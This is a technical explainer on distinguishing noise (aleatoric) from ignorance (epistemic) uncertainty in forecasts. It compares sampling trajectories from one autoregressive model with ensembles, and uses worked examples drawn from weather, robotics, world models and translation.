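# Separating noise from ignorance in forecasts: sampling one autoregressive model and comparing an ensemble of models

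## Two kinds of uncertainty and two ways of producing a spread of forecasts

A probabilistic forecast gives each possible outcome a probability, and it can be uncertain for two different reasons. Suppose one weather forecaster is very sure that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%, because a long record of similar days supports that figure. Another forecaster's best estimate is 20%, but it is based on very little data, and another month of observations might move it to 10% or 40%. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses this example, which goes back to Kull and Flach, to separate two kinds of uncertainty.

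*Aleatoric uncertainty* is uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if the model fully captured the process generating it. Nearly all of the first forecaster's uncertainty is of this kind. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about the process itself, which more data or a better model could reduce. The second forecaster has both, because the true chance may not be 20%, and even if it is, nobody can say whether it will rain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with someone who speaks no Swahili. That person might give even odds on a coin toss, and also on whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word.

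The names come from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and the Greek *epistēmē*, knowledge. Risk analysts used them before deep learning researchers did. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee made treating the two separately a foundation of its method for estimating earthquake hazard. In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the National Academies' review of that method, the reviewers objected that the line between the two depends on the model. Some machine-learning papers use the terms "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty" instead.

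Someone who must bet on tomorrow's weather right now has little use for the distinction, but it matters a good deal to someone who can postpone the decision or pay for more measurements, because measurements reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two components. A learning algorithm picks one model from a class, such as all neural networks of a given shape. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about whether it picked the best model in the class, which it may not do when data is limited. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the class contains any model that matches the true process. Collecting more data of the same sort reduces approximation uncertainty, but it does not correct the errors that come from using the wrong class.

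A forecaster can produce a spread of forecasts by running one model forward many times, sampling randomly at each step, or by training several models and comparing their forecasts. People often interpret the spread from the single model as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and the differences between models as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers disagree about how accurate this interpretation is.

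### Running one model forward

A one-step probabilistic model takes the history so far and returns a distribution for the next step. If the next step is a word or a category, the model outputs a probability for every option. If it is a temperature, the model may output two numbers, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a bell curve. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training such a network with a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the predicted distribution equals the true one. For the bell curve a standard choice is the negative log-likelihood, which for an observed value $y$ is, up to a constant,

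$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the variance is too small, the second term becomes very large whenever an observation falls far from the mean. If it is too large, the first term grows. For a fixed mean, the variance that minimises the average loss is the average squared error. The network therefore learns how noisy the process appears relative to its own predictions, whatever causes the errors.

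A forecast usually has to cover many steps, and the probability of a whole future is the product of one-step probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid \text{past}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, \text{past}).$$

This autoregressive factorisation is exact, since it is the chain rule of probability, but the factors are approximate because a trained model supplies them. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, point out that machine translation systems all have this form, and that nobody can evaluate such a model by going through every possible output. With $K$ options at each of $L$ steps, there are $K^L$ sequences, so ten options and twenty steps give $10^{20}$.

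Autoregressive sampling avoids this problem by drawing one step at a time and feeding each result back into the model as if it had happened. For example, a toy model of wet and dry days might give rain a 70% chance after a wet day and a 20% chance after a dry one. If the starting day is wet, the first simulated day has a 70% chance of rain. If that day is drawn as wet, the second day also has a 70% chance. If the second day is then drawn as dry, the chance of rain on the third day is 20%. Drawing every day in turn produces a trajectory, which is one complete simulated future. Repeating the process with fresh random draws produces a set of trajectories in which each sequence appears about as often as the product formula implies (wet, wet, dry has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147).

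Feeding back an actual draw is essential for producing a spread of forecasts. Feeding back the model's average prediction takes less computation but produces only one trajectory. Drawing also preserves the links between steps, so a wet Monday makes a wet Tuesday more likely within the same trajectory.

We can then estimate the probability of a future event as the fraction of trajectories in which it happens. The toy model implies a 0.7³ = 0.343 chance of three wet days in a row, and 1,000 trajectories would estimate this with a standard error of about 0.015. More trajectories reduce only this simulation error. If the true chance of rain after a wet day is 60%, the estimate still converges to 0.343, but the correct probability is 0.216.

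### Training several models

A model ensemble is a set of separately trained models of the same process, called its members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average the members' predicted distributions with equal weights to produce one forecast. The members have to differ from one another, and there are several ways to achieve this.

The simplest way to get different models is to change the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In training, the seed determines the network's initial weights and the order in which the algorithm runs through the data. A deep ensemble varies only the seed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest five networks by default and train each on the full dataset. Seeds make a difference because a neural network has many good solutions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes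 earlier findings that networks from different seeds end up in distinct low-error regions, separated by barriers of high error. Two such networks can agree on the training data but give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

The bootstrap changes the data as well. From a dataset of $N$ points, each member gets its own set of $N$ points, drawn at random with replacement, so some points appear several times and others not at all. This imitates having collected a different sample. A given point appears in a member's set with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1-1/e \approx 0.632$ for large $N$. Each network therefore trains on only about 63% of the distinct data points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) still used the bootstrap, with five members, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of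 Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* to learn the physics of simulated robots from little data. In the analysis of *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), a bootstrap estimate adds together the variation due to random training and data sampling, whereas a deep ensemble relies on random training alone.

Members can also differ in architecture or training settings. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) presents a method for automatically building ensembles of networks with different architectures, and reports better-calibrated uncertainty than deep ensembles give. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) varies training settings along with the initial weights. Varying the architecture is more interesting here because the members then come from different model classes. Differences between their forecasts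 can reflect uncertainty about which class is right, which new seeds and resampled data cannot reveal.

An ensemble of five models requires five times as much training as a single model. Gillis and Trappenberg note that five is still a common choice, with diminishing returns beyond it.

The word "ensemble" is ambiguous in weather forecasting, where it has long meant a set of simulated futures, whether one model or several produced them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a machine-learned system called AIFS ENS. According to *AIFS ENS v2*, the version in operation since May 2026 produces a 51-member forecast four times a day, reaching 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. All 51 members are trajectories of a single trained model. As Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the system injects noise inside the network, and a different random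 seed gives a different member. The seed is applied at forecast time and doesn't change the trained weights. Most of the members also start from slightly different estimates of the current state of the atmosphere, so their spread combines the model's noise with uncertainty about the current weather.

Google DeepMind's weather model FGN uses both procedures. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) represents aleatoric uncertainty with a random noise vector that enters at each step, and epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of separately trained networks. The paper uses "ensemble" in both senses, because it also calls forecasts that differ only in their noise "ensemble members".

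### Splitting the total

There are two standard ways to divide an ensemble's overall uncertainty into a part within the members and a part between them. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) describes both for a posterior, the distribution over possible models given a prior and the data. In practice, the members of an ensemble are often treated as draws from the posterior. Let $y$ be the outcome and $\theta$ the model.

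For variance, the total is the average variance within members plus the variance of the members' means:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid \theta)] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]).$$

If one member forecasts 18 degrees and another 22, each with a variance of 4, the first term is 4. Each mean is 2 degrees from their average of 20, so the second term is also 4, and the total is 8. Depeweg and colleagues interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic.

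The other split uses entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, which measures how open a set of outcomes is: 0 bits for a certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin. The entropy of the averaged forecast is the average entropy within members plus the mutual information between outcome and model:

$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)] + I(y;\theta).$$

Mutual information is how much learning which model is correct would reduce the entropy of the outcome, on average. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that the term is large when ensemble members disagree and zero when they agree.

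An example with two ensemble members forecasting rain shows what the splits measure. In the first case, both members give rain a probability of 0.5. In the second, one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9.

| Members' forecasts | Average forecast | Variance: total = within + between | Entropy in bits: total = within + mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 | 1 = 1 + 0 |
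| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 | 1 = 0.47 + 0.53 |

The average forecast is 0.5 in both cases, and the totals are also the same, but only the second pair disagrees. Someone who saw only the average could not tell the two cases apart.

For a yes-or-no event, the two splits detect the same differences between ensemble members, but for other outcomes their results can differ. Suppose two members both forecast a mean of 20 degrees, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of their means is zero, but the mutual information is positive because their estimates of how noisy the weather is differ.

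Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split on choosing which data to collect next. In one toy task, they drew 750 points from a curve whose noise level varied along its length, with most points in the centre and at the edges of the range. Mutual information was highest in the thinly sampled stretches, which total entropy did not single out. Choosing new points by mutual information gave better predictions than choosing by total entropy on two of three test problems and about equally good predictions on the third.

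Simulating trajectories also requires deciding whether each one keeps the same member throughout or switches between members along the way. Suppose the two members that give rain probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 do so every day, regardless of the day before. If each trajectory keeps its member, the chance of two wet days is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, which is 0.41. If each trajectory instead picks a member at random at every step, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Chua and colleagues tried both. They observe that keeping the member suits a world whose rules are unknown but fixed, and that it leaves the two uncertainties separable. Malinin and Gales also find that only this version is fully consistent with uncertainty measured over whole sequences, although it is not clear in advance which version predicts better.

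Once the trajectories are grouped by member, the average variance within groups estimates the aleatoric term, and the variance of the group means estimates the epistemic term. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) describes an ensemble of this kind, with five models that differ only in their training seeds and 40 trajectories per patient from each model, 200 in total. It reports the epistemic share of the variance at every future step, though it computes the aleatoric term by formula from the networks' outputs.

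With few trajectories per member, the members appear to disagree more than they do. The mean of a member's $n$ trajectories has a sampling variance of $v/n$, where $v$ is the variance within the member, and this adds to the measured disagreement. At 40 trajectories per member, the added variance is 2.5% of $v$. Chua and colleagues found 20 trajectories across five members sufficient for controlling their robots, but with four trajectories per member the added variance is 25% of $v$, and even five identical models would appear to disagree.

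## The view that sampling shows the noise and the ensemble shows the ignorance

A trained model has one fixed set of rules for how the process moves from one step to the next. Its trajectories differ only because of the random draws, so their spread is the model's estimate of the noise. The spread doesn't reveal errors in the rules, because every trajectory uses the same rules. The members of an ensemble are trained separately, so they can learn different rules. They should learn nearly the same rules where the data determine how the process behaves, but can differ where the data are insufficient. On this view, sampling one model measures aleatoric uncertainty, and comparing members measures epistemic uncertainty.

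Chua and colleagues describe an ensemble as a collection of plausible models that together represent uncertainty about the true dynamics, the rules by which a system's state changes. Google DeepMind's FGN weather model also uses ensemble members to represent this uncertainty, and it uses noise to represent randomness in the weather itself.

The full procedure samples at two levels, first over members and then over trajectories:

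1. Train $B$ members, for example on bootstrapped versions of the data.
2. From the current state, run each member forward $P$ times. Each trajectory keeps the same member from its first step to its last.
3. Compute the quantity of interest from every trajectory. For member $b$, record the mean $m_b$ and the sample variance $s_b^2$ of its $P$ values.
4. Take the average of the $s_b^2$ as the aleatoric variance and the variance of the $m_b$ as the epistemic variance.

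The quantity of interest can be anything that a trajectory determines, such as the final temperature, the highest temperature reached or the number of wet days. Estimating its uncertainty doesn't require a formula for how uncertainty accumulates over the steps, because the spread of the sampled trajectories already reflects that accumulation.

Step 2 keeps the same member for the whole trajectory because the true dynamics, though unknown, do not change during the forecast. If a robot's leg is heavier than the data suggest, it is heavier at every time step. A trajectory that switches members would simulate a leg whose weight changes at random from one time step to the next.

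### A random walk with an unknown drift

A simple example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a quantity moves at each step by a constant drift $\mu$ plus random noise with variance 1:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \mu + \varepsilon_t.$$

A forecaster knows the noise variance but not the drift, and estimates the drift as the average of $n = 100$ past steps. That average has a variance of $1/n = 0.01$ and a standard error of 0.1. If the forecaster fits each ensemble member to a bootstrap sample of the data, the members' drift estimates vary by about the same amount.

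Over a forecast of $T$ steps, the noise contributes $T$ independent terms, each with variance 1. The drift contributes a single error repeated $T$ times, and multiplying an error by $T$ multiplies its variance by $T^2$. The total is

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_T) = T + \frac{T^2}{n}.$$

At $T = 10$ the noise accounts for 10 and the drift for 1. At $T = 100$ they account for 100 each. The two terms are equal when $T = n$, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record.

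A single model's forecast variance includes only the first term. At $T = 10$ the omission hardly matters, but at $T = 100$ the forecast variance is 100 while the true variance of the forecast error is 200. The model's 95% interval, 19.6 on either side of the forecast, would contain the outcome only about 83% of the time. A large ensemble that keeps its members gives the correct total of 200.

The split also responds to more data as the definitions require. With 400 past steps instead of 100, the noise term at $T = 100$ stays at 100 and the drift term falls to 25. The strongest argument for the view is that, in a case simple enough to check by hand, each procedure measures exactly the uncertainty it is supposed to measure.

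Redrawing the member at every step makes the drift errors independent across steps, so they largely cancel. The second term shrinks from $T^2/n$ to $T/n$, which is 0.1 at $T = 10$ and 1 at $T = 100$. The total at $T = 100$ is then 101, barely more than the 100 from sampling a single model.

Some methods share information between members even more closely. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the ensemble's mean prediction to advance the simulation and records the variance across members at each step as a warning signal. In the random walk, all members would then start each step from the same position, so their predictions would differ only by one step's worth of drift, however far ahead the forecast went.

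| How the simulation uses the members | Variance from the drift, T = 10 | Variance from the drift, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each trajectory keeps one member | 1 | 100 |
| Each trajectory redraws its member at every step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Every member continues from the ensemble mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The same thing happens in real systems. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested RWM-U, a learned five-member ensemble that simulates a four-legged robot. The released code feeds every member the ensemble mean. At 100 steps, the true value fell within one standard deviation of the forecast 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a calibrated bell curve. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the 4.6% to 33%.

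That is a large improvement from changing only the simulation, with no retraining, but 33% is still about half of what it should be. One reason Singh gives is that the five members share most of their network, so they can disagree only about what the shared part passes on to them. Singh tested one robot with one gait. RWM-U's developers use the disagreement to penalize risky actions and do not claim that it gives calibrated intervals.

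### Keeping the two parts separate

Step 4 of the procedure needs a correction when each member has few trajectories, because the noise left in the member means then counts as disagreement. In the random walk, the expected variance of those means is

$$\frac{T^2}{n} + \frac{T}{P},$$

where the second term is the leftover noise. At $T = 10$ with 4 trajectories per member, it is 10/4 = 2.5. The variance of the member means then has an expected value of 3.5, although the drift accounts for only 1.

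The correction is to estimate the leftover noise from the spread within members and subtract it:

$$\hat V_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(m_b-\bar m)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{P}\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}s_b^2,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the member means and each $s_b^2$ uses the divisor $P-1$. In the example this gives 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 on average. Statisticians make the same subtraction when they compare groups in an analysis of variance.

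But the corrected estimate is right only on average. With 5 members and 4 trajectories each, it has a standard deviation of about 2.6 around the true value of 1, and it is negative about 40% of the time. Even unlimited trajectories would only reduce the standard deviation to about 0.7, because five members still provide only five values of the drift. Reducing it further to 0.2 would take about 50 members, and training another model usually takes far more compute than running another trajectory.

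Another remedy is to give every member the same sequences of random draws. In the random walk, the noise then shifts all the member means equally and cancels when the forecaster compares them, so no subtraction is needed. In a model where noise and rules interact, the noise only partly cancels. The problem does not arise when a network outputs its forecast directly as a mean and a variance. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) computes both terms from such outputs for pedestrian movements.

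Ignorance can also end up in the noise term, because a network learns its variance output from its own errors. If a member's mean is off by 1 in a region where the noise variance is 1, the variance that fits the data best is 2. If other members are off in other directions, the same error also adds to the disagreement between members. *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2023) calls this double counting.

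They first train the ensemble, then train a second network to generate the differences between observed trajectories and the forecasts of a randomly chosen member. During training, they score the sum of the member's forecast and the generated difference, so the second network has to add only the variation that the members leave out. On two simulated tasks, a robot arm and an aircraft, this method matched the distribution of observed trajectories more closely than a standard network with a variance output did.

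Sampling can also show too little noise. Singh found that the noise estimates in RWM-U shrink towards zero because the training code draws a prediction from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and penalises its squared distance from the observed value $y$. The expected penalty is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma = 0$ no matter how noisy the robot is. Trajectories sampled from such a model would show almost no noise. The view therefore depends on a training loss that rewards accurate variances, such as the negative log-likelihood.

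### PETS

The best-known use of the procedure is PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018 to control simulated robots. PETS trains its five bootstrapped members on the movements recorded so far. To choose an action, it generates many candidate action sequences and simulates each with 20 trajectories, which the paper calls particles. It picks the sequence with the highest average reward, carries out only the first action and plans again from the new state. After each trial, it adds the new data and retrains the members.

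Chua and colleagues call the method TS1 when each particle redraws its member at every step, and TS∞ when it keeps the same member throughout.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials" compared four types of model on four control tasks. Ensembles of probabilistic networks, which output a distribution for the next state, performed best overall, followed by single probabilistic networks. Ensembles of deterministic networks, which output only a point, came third, and single deterministic networks came last. On the simulated "half-cheetah" running task, the probabilistic ensemble method, PETS, needed 8 times less data than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization, two methods that learn without a model of the dynamics.

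How uncertainty was propagated mattered much less than the type of model. Besides TS1 and TS∞, the paper tested feeding back only the mean prediction, and moment matching, which replaces the particles at each step with fresh draws from a single bell curve. The more advanced techniques improved results only slightly, and moment matching was unreliable on the harder tasks.

The random walk suggests why. At $T = 10$, keeping the member gives a total variance of 11 and redrawing it gives 10.1, but the average forecast is the same. PETS ranks its plans by average reward and replans after every action, so the exact width of the spread matters little. Its results are good evidence that modelling both noise and ignorance improves control, but much weaker evidence that the split between them is accurate, because PETS never uses the split. Chua and colleagues mention exploration as an application but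 leave it for later work.

*HopCast* (2025) measured the spread and found that trajectory sampling was, on average, better calibrated than feeding back the mean or matching moments. Moment matching produced intervals that were too wide. Adding ensemble members widened the spread until it levelled off, in some cases while the model was still overconfident.

The case for separating the two uncertainties is clearer in exploration. A robot that explores by seeking high variance may keep returning to a noisy region where it learns nothing from more data. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) extends PETS with separate estimates, so that the planner can avoid noisy outcomes while seeking out unfamiliar ones. Depeweg and colleagues had earlier proposed a criterion that lets an expert set separate weights for avoiding noise and avoiding model errors.

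### Stopping simulations when members disagree

Recent work on world models, which are learned simulators of an environment, mostly uses disagreement among ensemble members as a warning. Many robots learn by practising inside a world model, where trial and error takes few resources. The danger is model exploitation, in which training finds actions that earn high rewards only because the simulator is wrong and that fail in reality. If the members disagree most where the simulator is least reliable, a simple defence is to end a trajectory when their disagreement becomes too large.

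*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) based the length of each simulated trajectory on the models' disagreement. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) added a way to remove that disagreement from the simulated states. They argued that the usual method, TS1, makes simulations too noisy. In their random-walk example, trajectories from five very small networks spread out much further than real ones.

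This is consistent with the earlier result that redrawing members gives too little spread, because that result concerned where the walk ends up, not the noise in each step. In the random walk with unknown drift, redrawing members gives each step a variance of 1 + 1/n = 1.01, slightly more than the true noise variance of 1. In Frauenknecht and colleagues' example, disagreement between the networks added much more than 1% to the variance, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01 per step and the networks had little training.

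Their method, Infoprop, is meant to recover the noise alone. In the earlier example, two members forecast 18 and 22 degrees, each with a noise variance of 4. Infoprop merges them into one estimate with a mean of 20 and a variance of 4. It then draws a value from a randomly chosen member. Such draws have a total variance of 8, half of which comes from disagreement. Infoprop moves the draw towards the merged mean, keeping 4/(4 + 4) = 1/2 of the distance, so a draw of 24 becomes 22. Halving the distance reduces the variance to 8/4 = 2. Infoprop then adds fresh noise with a variance of 2, so the result has a variance of 4, which is the noise variance without the disagreement.

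The amount of fresh noise also indicates how far the simulation can be trusted. When members agree exactly, the fraction is 1 and no fresh noise is added. As disagreement grows, the original draw provides less information about what the real system would have done. Infoprop measures this loss of information as entropy and ends a trajectory when the loss at a single step, or the running total, passes a threshold. On a simulated hopping robot, it allowed trajectories of up to 100 steps, compared with 10 or 11 for two earlier methods. The resulting controllers generally did at least as well as those from the earlier methods, but training became unstable on a humanoid robot. The method also assumes that, in the region where it trusts the model, the members are right on average and do not underestimate the noise.

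*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world driving and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. The paper also describes a safety method from *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a filter to steer the robot away from both failures and uncertain regions. This method cut failures a hundredfold compared with standard approaches. It likewise stops a simulation early when too much uncertainty has accumulated.

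Other recent systems use simpler rules. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a trajectory when the largest difference between any two ensemble members passes a threshold. Without this rule, the method did worse than the baseline it was meant to improve. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which trains a real robot hand, reduces the influence of simulated experience on learning when disagreement is high and counts high disagreement against an action.

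*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) applies a stopping rule while the world model is still in training. Early in training, long trajectories consist mostly of accumulated errors, so the rule cuts them short and lets them lengthen as the ensemble members converge. Compared with always simulating 32 steps, the rule reduced simulation by 72% and lowered the forecast error at 160 steps from 0.429 to 0.389. Always simulating 8 steps reduced simulation by 66% and gave the lowest error over 32 steps, but its error at 160 steps was 0.458. Most of the reduction in simulation therefore comes from using shorter trajectories, while using the members' disagreement to decide when to stop improves accuracy far ahead.

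A stopping rule requires less of the ensemble than a forecast interval does. It needs disagreement to be larger where errors are larger, but the absolute size of the disagreement matters little if the user can adjust the threshold. In Singh's tests of RWM-U, the rank correlation between disagreement and error at 100 steps was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical ordering, even though the intervals were far too narrow.

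### Text and other outputs without a useful average

Variance is a poor measure when a forecast has several distinct outcomes. Suppose one member predicts that a car at a junction will end up 10 metres to the left or right, with equal probability. Another predicts a bell curve centred between the two, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The means and variances are identical, so the variance split gives zero disagreement, even though the second member assigns the highest probability to the middle and the first assigns it none.

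In *Stochasticity in Motion*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024) therefore use entropy to measure uncertainty in forecasts of vehicle trajectories. They draw the same number of samples from each ensemble member's forecast and use them to estimate the entropy of the pooled forecast and of each individual forecast. The pooled entropy minus the average individual entropy gives the mutual information.

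For text there is no alternative, since two translations of a sentence have no average. Malinin and Gales worked out the entropy version for word sequences in 2020. There are far too many possible sentences to add up, so the entropies must come from sampling. The procedure again has two levels: pick a member $\theta_s$ at random, let it generate a whole sentence $y_s$, and then compute the probability of that sentence under every member. After $S$ repetitions, the estimate of the mutual information is

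$$\hat I = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\ln\frac{P(y_s\mid\theta_s)}{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}P(y_s\mid\theta_b)}.$$

If all members give the sentence the same probability, its term is zero. If the other members give it almost no probability, the ratio approaches its maximum of $B$. Malinin and Gales also divide by the sentence's length, so that length alone does not make a sentence look more uncertain. Leftover noise does not inflate this estimate on average, because each member gives the exact probability of any sentence.

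Keeping one member throughout a sentence corresponds to averaging the probabilities of whole sentences, while switching members corresponds to averaging at every word. In the weather example, one member gives rain a probability of 0.1 every day and the other gives 0.9. Averaging over whole two-day sequences gives a forecast with an entropy of 1.68 bits, of which 0.94 lie within the members and 0.74 are mutual information. Averaging day by day gives an entropy of 2 bits, which leaves 1.06 bits for the disagreement. That figure is too high, because learning which of two equally likely members is correct provides at most 1 bit, and the excess grows with each additional day.

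Averaging at every word nevertheless worked slightly better in practice. Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models and six speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting weights. On clean speech, a single model got 5.6% of words wrong, whole-sentence averaging 4.5% and word-by-word averaging 4.2%. They suggest word-by-word averaging did better because the search for the best sentence proceeds word by word. Instead of sampling purely at random, they also used that search to select a handful of the most probable candidates, which they weighted by probability.

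Separating the two uncertainties helped most clearly when the English-to-German models were given French sentences. The models tended to copy the French words into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower for French than for English, and it scored at most 27% as a detector of French input, where 50% is chance. A measure of disagreement called reverse mutual information scored about 80%. It uses sentences from the ensemble as a whole and averages how much less probable they are under the individual members, which avoids sampling from each member separately. Ordinary mutual information scored 65% with word-by-word averaging and only 23% with whole-sentence averaging, even though whole-sentence averaging is more consistent in theory.

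Total uncertainty was sometimes as useful a signal as disagreement, or a better one. In speech recognition, it detected unfamiliar recordings about as well as disagreement. It worked best for finding sentences that the models had translated or transcribed badly, as one might expect, since a model can make mistakes on both ambiguous and unfamiliar sentences.

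## The view that disagreement between members shows only part of what is unknown

The members of an ensemble can all agree and still be wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that this is common, and that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". Waegeman also wrote, with Hüllermeier, the 2019 survey that sets out the standard distinction between noise and ignorance.

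Their argument builds on a division that Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, made between three sources of error:

- Training randomness: another seed would have produced a different model.
- Data variability: another sample from the same process would have produced a different model.
- Misspecification: no model in the class matches the true process, so even the best one is off.

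Let $\hat h$ be the prediction of the trained model, $\hat h^*$ that of the model in the class that fits the collected data best, $h^*$ that of the best model in the class given unlimited data, and $f^*$ the best possible prediction. The total error is then

$$\hat h - f^* = \underbrace{(\hat h - \hat h^*)}_{\text{training randomness}} + \underbrace{(\hat h^* - h^*)}_{\text{data variability}} + \underbrace{(h^* - f^*)}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

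Retraining the model, even on a newly collected dataset, does not change the misspecification term, so no measure based on the variance between the resulting models can include it.

Jiménez and colleagues add that networks can be systematically wrong even when their model class contains the truth. Developers stop training early or penalise large weights to keep a network from fitting random quirks in its data. This regularisation reduces variance but adds systematic error, so the ensemble's members may agree more closely while their average forecast moves away from the truth.

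The uncertainty an ensemble can show depends on what its builder varies. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes that a poor choice of architecture affects every member in a similar way, so ensembles can't reliably reveal it.

| How the members differ | Training randomness | Data variability | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | Yes | No | No |
| Bootstrap and seeds | Yes | Approximately | No |
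| Architectures and seeds | Yes | No | Only differences between the architectures tried |

Huang and colleagues also proved that averaging $M$ members trained on the same data divides the variance from training randomness by $M$ but leaves the variance from data variability unchanged. Disagreement between the members of a deep ensemble therefore measures the variance from training randomness, which averaging mostly removes, and misses the variance from data variability.

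### When members share the same data

The random walk with an unknown drift shows how much the disagreement between members can miss. Suppose the true drift is 0.2 per step, but the 100 recorded steps happen to average 0.3. That average is the single best estimate of the drift, so training reaches it from any starting point. Members with different seeds therefore all forecast a rise of 30 over the next 100 steps, however many there are, when the expected rise is 20. Their disagreement gives an epistemic variance of zero, but the correct value at $T = 100$ is 100, so an error of 10 is typical.

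Bootstrapped members do much better because their drift estimates vary. With many members, the variance of their forecasts averages about 99, although it varies by about 14 from one dataset to another because the resamples can only reuse the recorded steps.

Neural networks rarely have a single best solution, so training with different seeds usually produces some disagreement between members. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that the size of this disagreement can reflect a training setting instead of the missing information. Young analysed linear models with more parameters than data points, which can fit the data in infinitely many ways. In directions that the data do not constrain, each model keeps its random starting weights. If those weights have standard deviation $\alpha$ and the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation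 $\tau$, the variance between members is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct epistemic variance. Doubling the scale of the starting weights therefore quadruples the reported uncertainty, even though the available information about the process is unchanged. Ensembles of 256 models, with 60 parameters and 20 data points, matched this formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Young also describes a case where better training removes the disagreement. Each member trains on many simulated problems. In each problem, a hidden coin toss sets the chance of an event to either 10% or 90%, and the available data don't indicate which. A forecast of 50% gets the best average score, so well-trained members all give it. The epistemic uncertainty is still 0.53 bits, which is the information about the event that someone would gain by learning the result of the toss.

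In Young's experiment, the disagreement among eight members fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. An ensemble drawn from the posterior would have half its members at 10% and half at 90%, and its disagreement would be correct. A calibration test does not detect the problem, because the event happens half the time.

Young places practical ensembles between these two extremes. The coin example applies to models that learn from many related problems, while the linear example is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble trained on one dataset.

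### When no member can represent the pattern

Misspecification can also make ignorance look like noise. Suppose a process has two on/off inputs, and all four combinations are equally common. The outcome is 2 above average when the inputs match and 2 below when they differ, plus noise with a variance of 1. A model that adds up a separate effect for each input cannot represent this pattern, so its best fit predicts the average every time.

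Its squared error is then $2^2 + 1 = 5$ on average, so every member fits a noise variance of 5. Because the members agree, the standard split gives an aleatoric variance of 5 and an epistemic variance of zero. But 4 of those 5 units would disappear if the model had one more term for whether the inputs match. More data of the same kind only narrows the members' estimates around 5, and bootstrapping doesn't help either.

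Jiménez and colleagues give the general formula for a network that outputs a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2,$$

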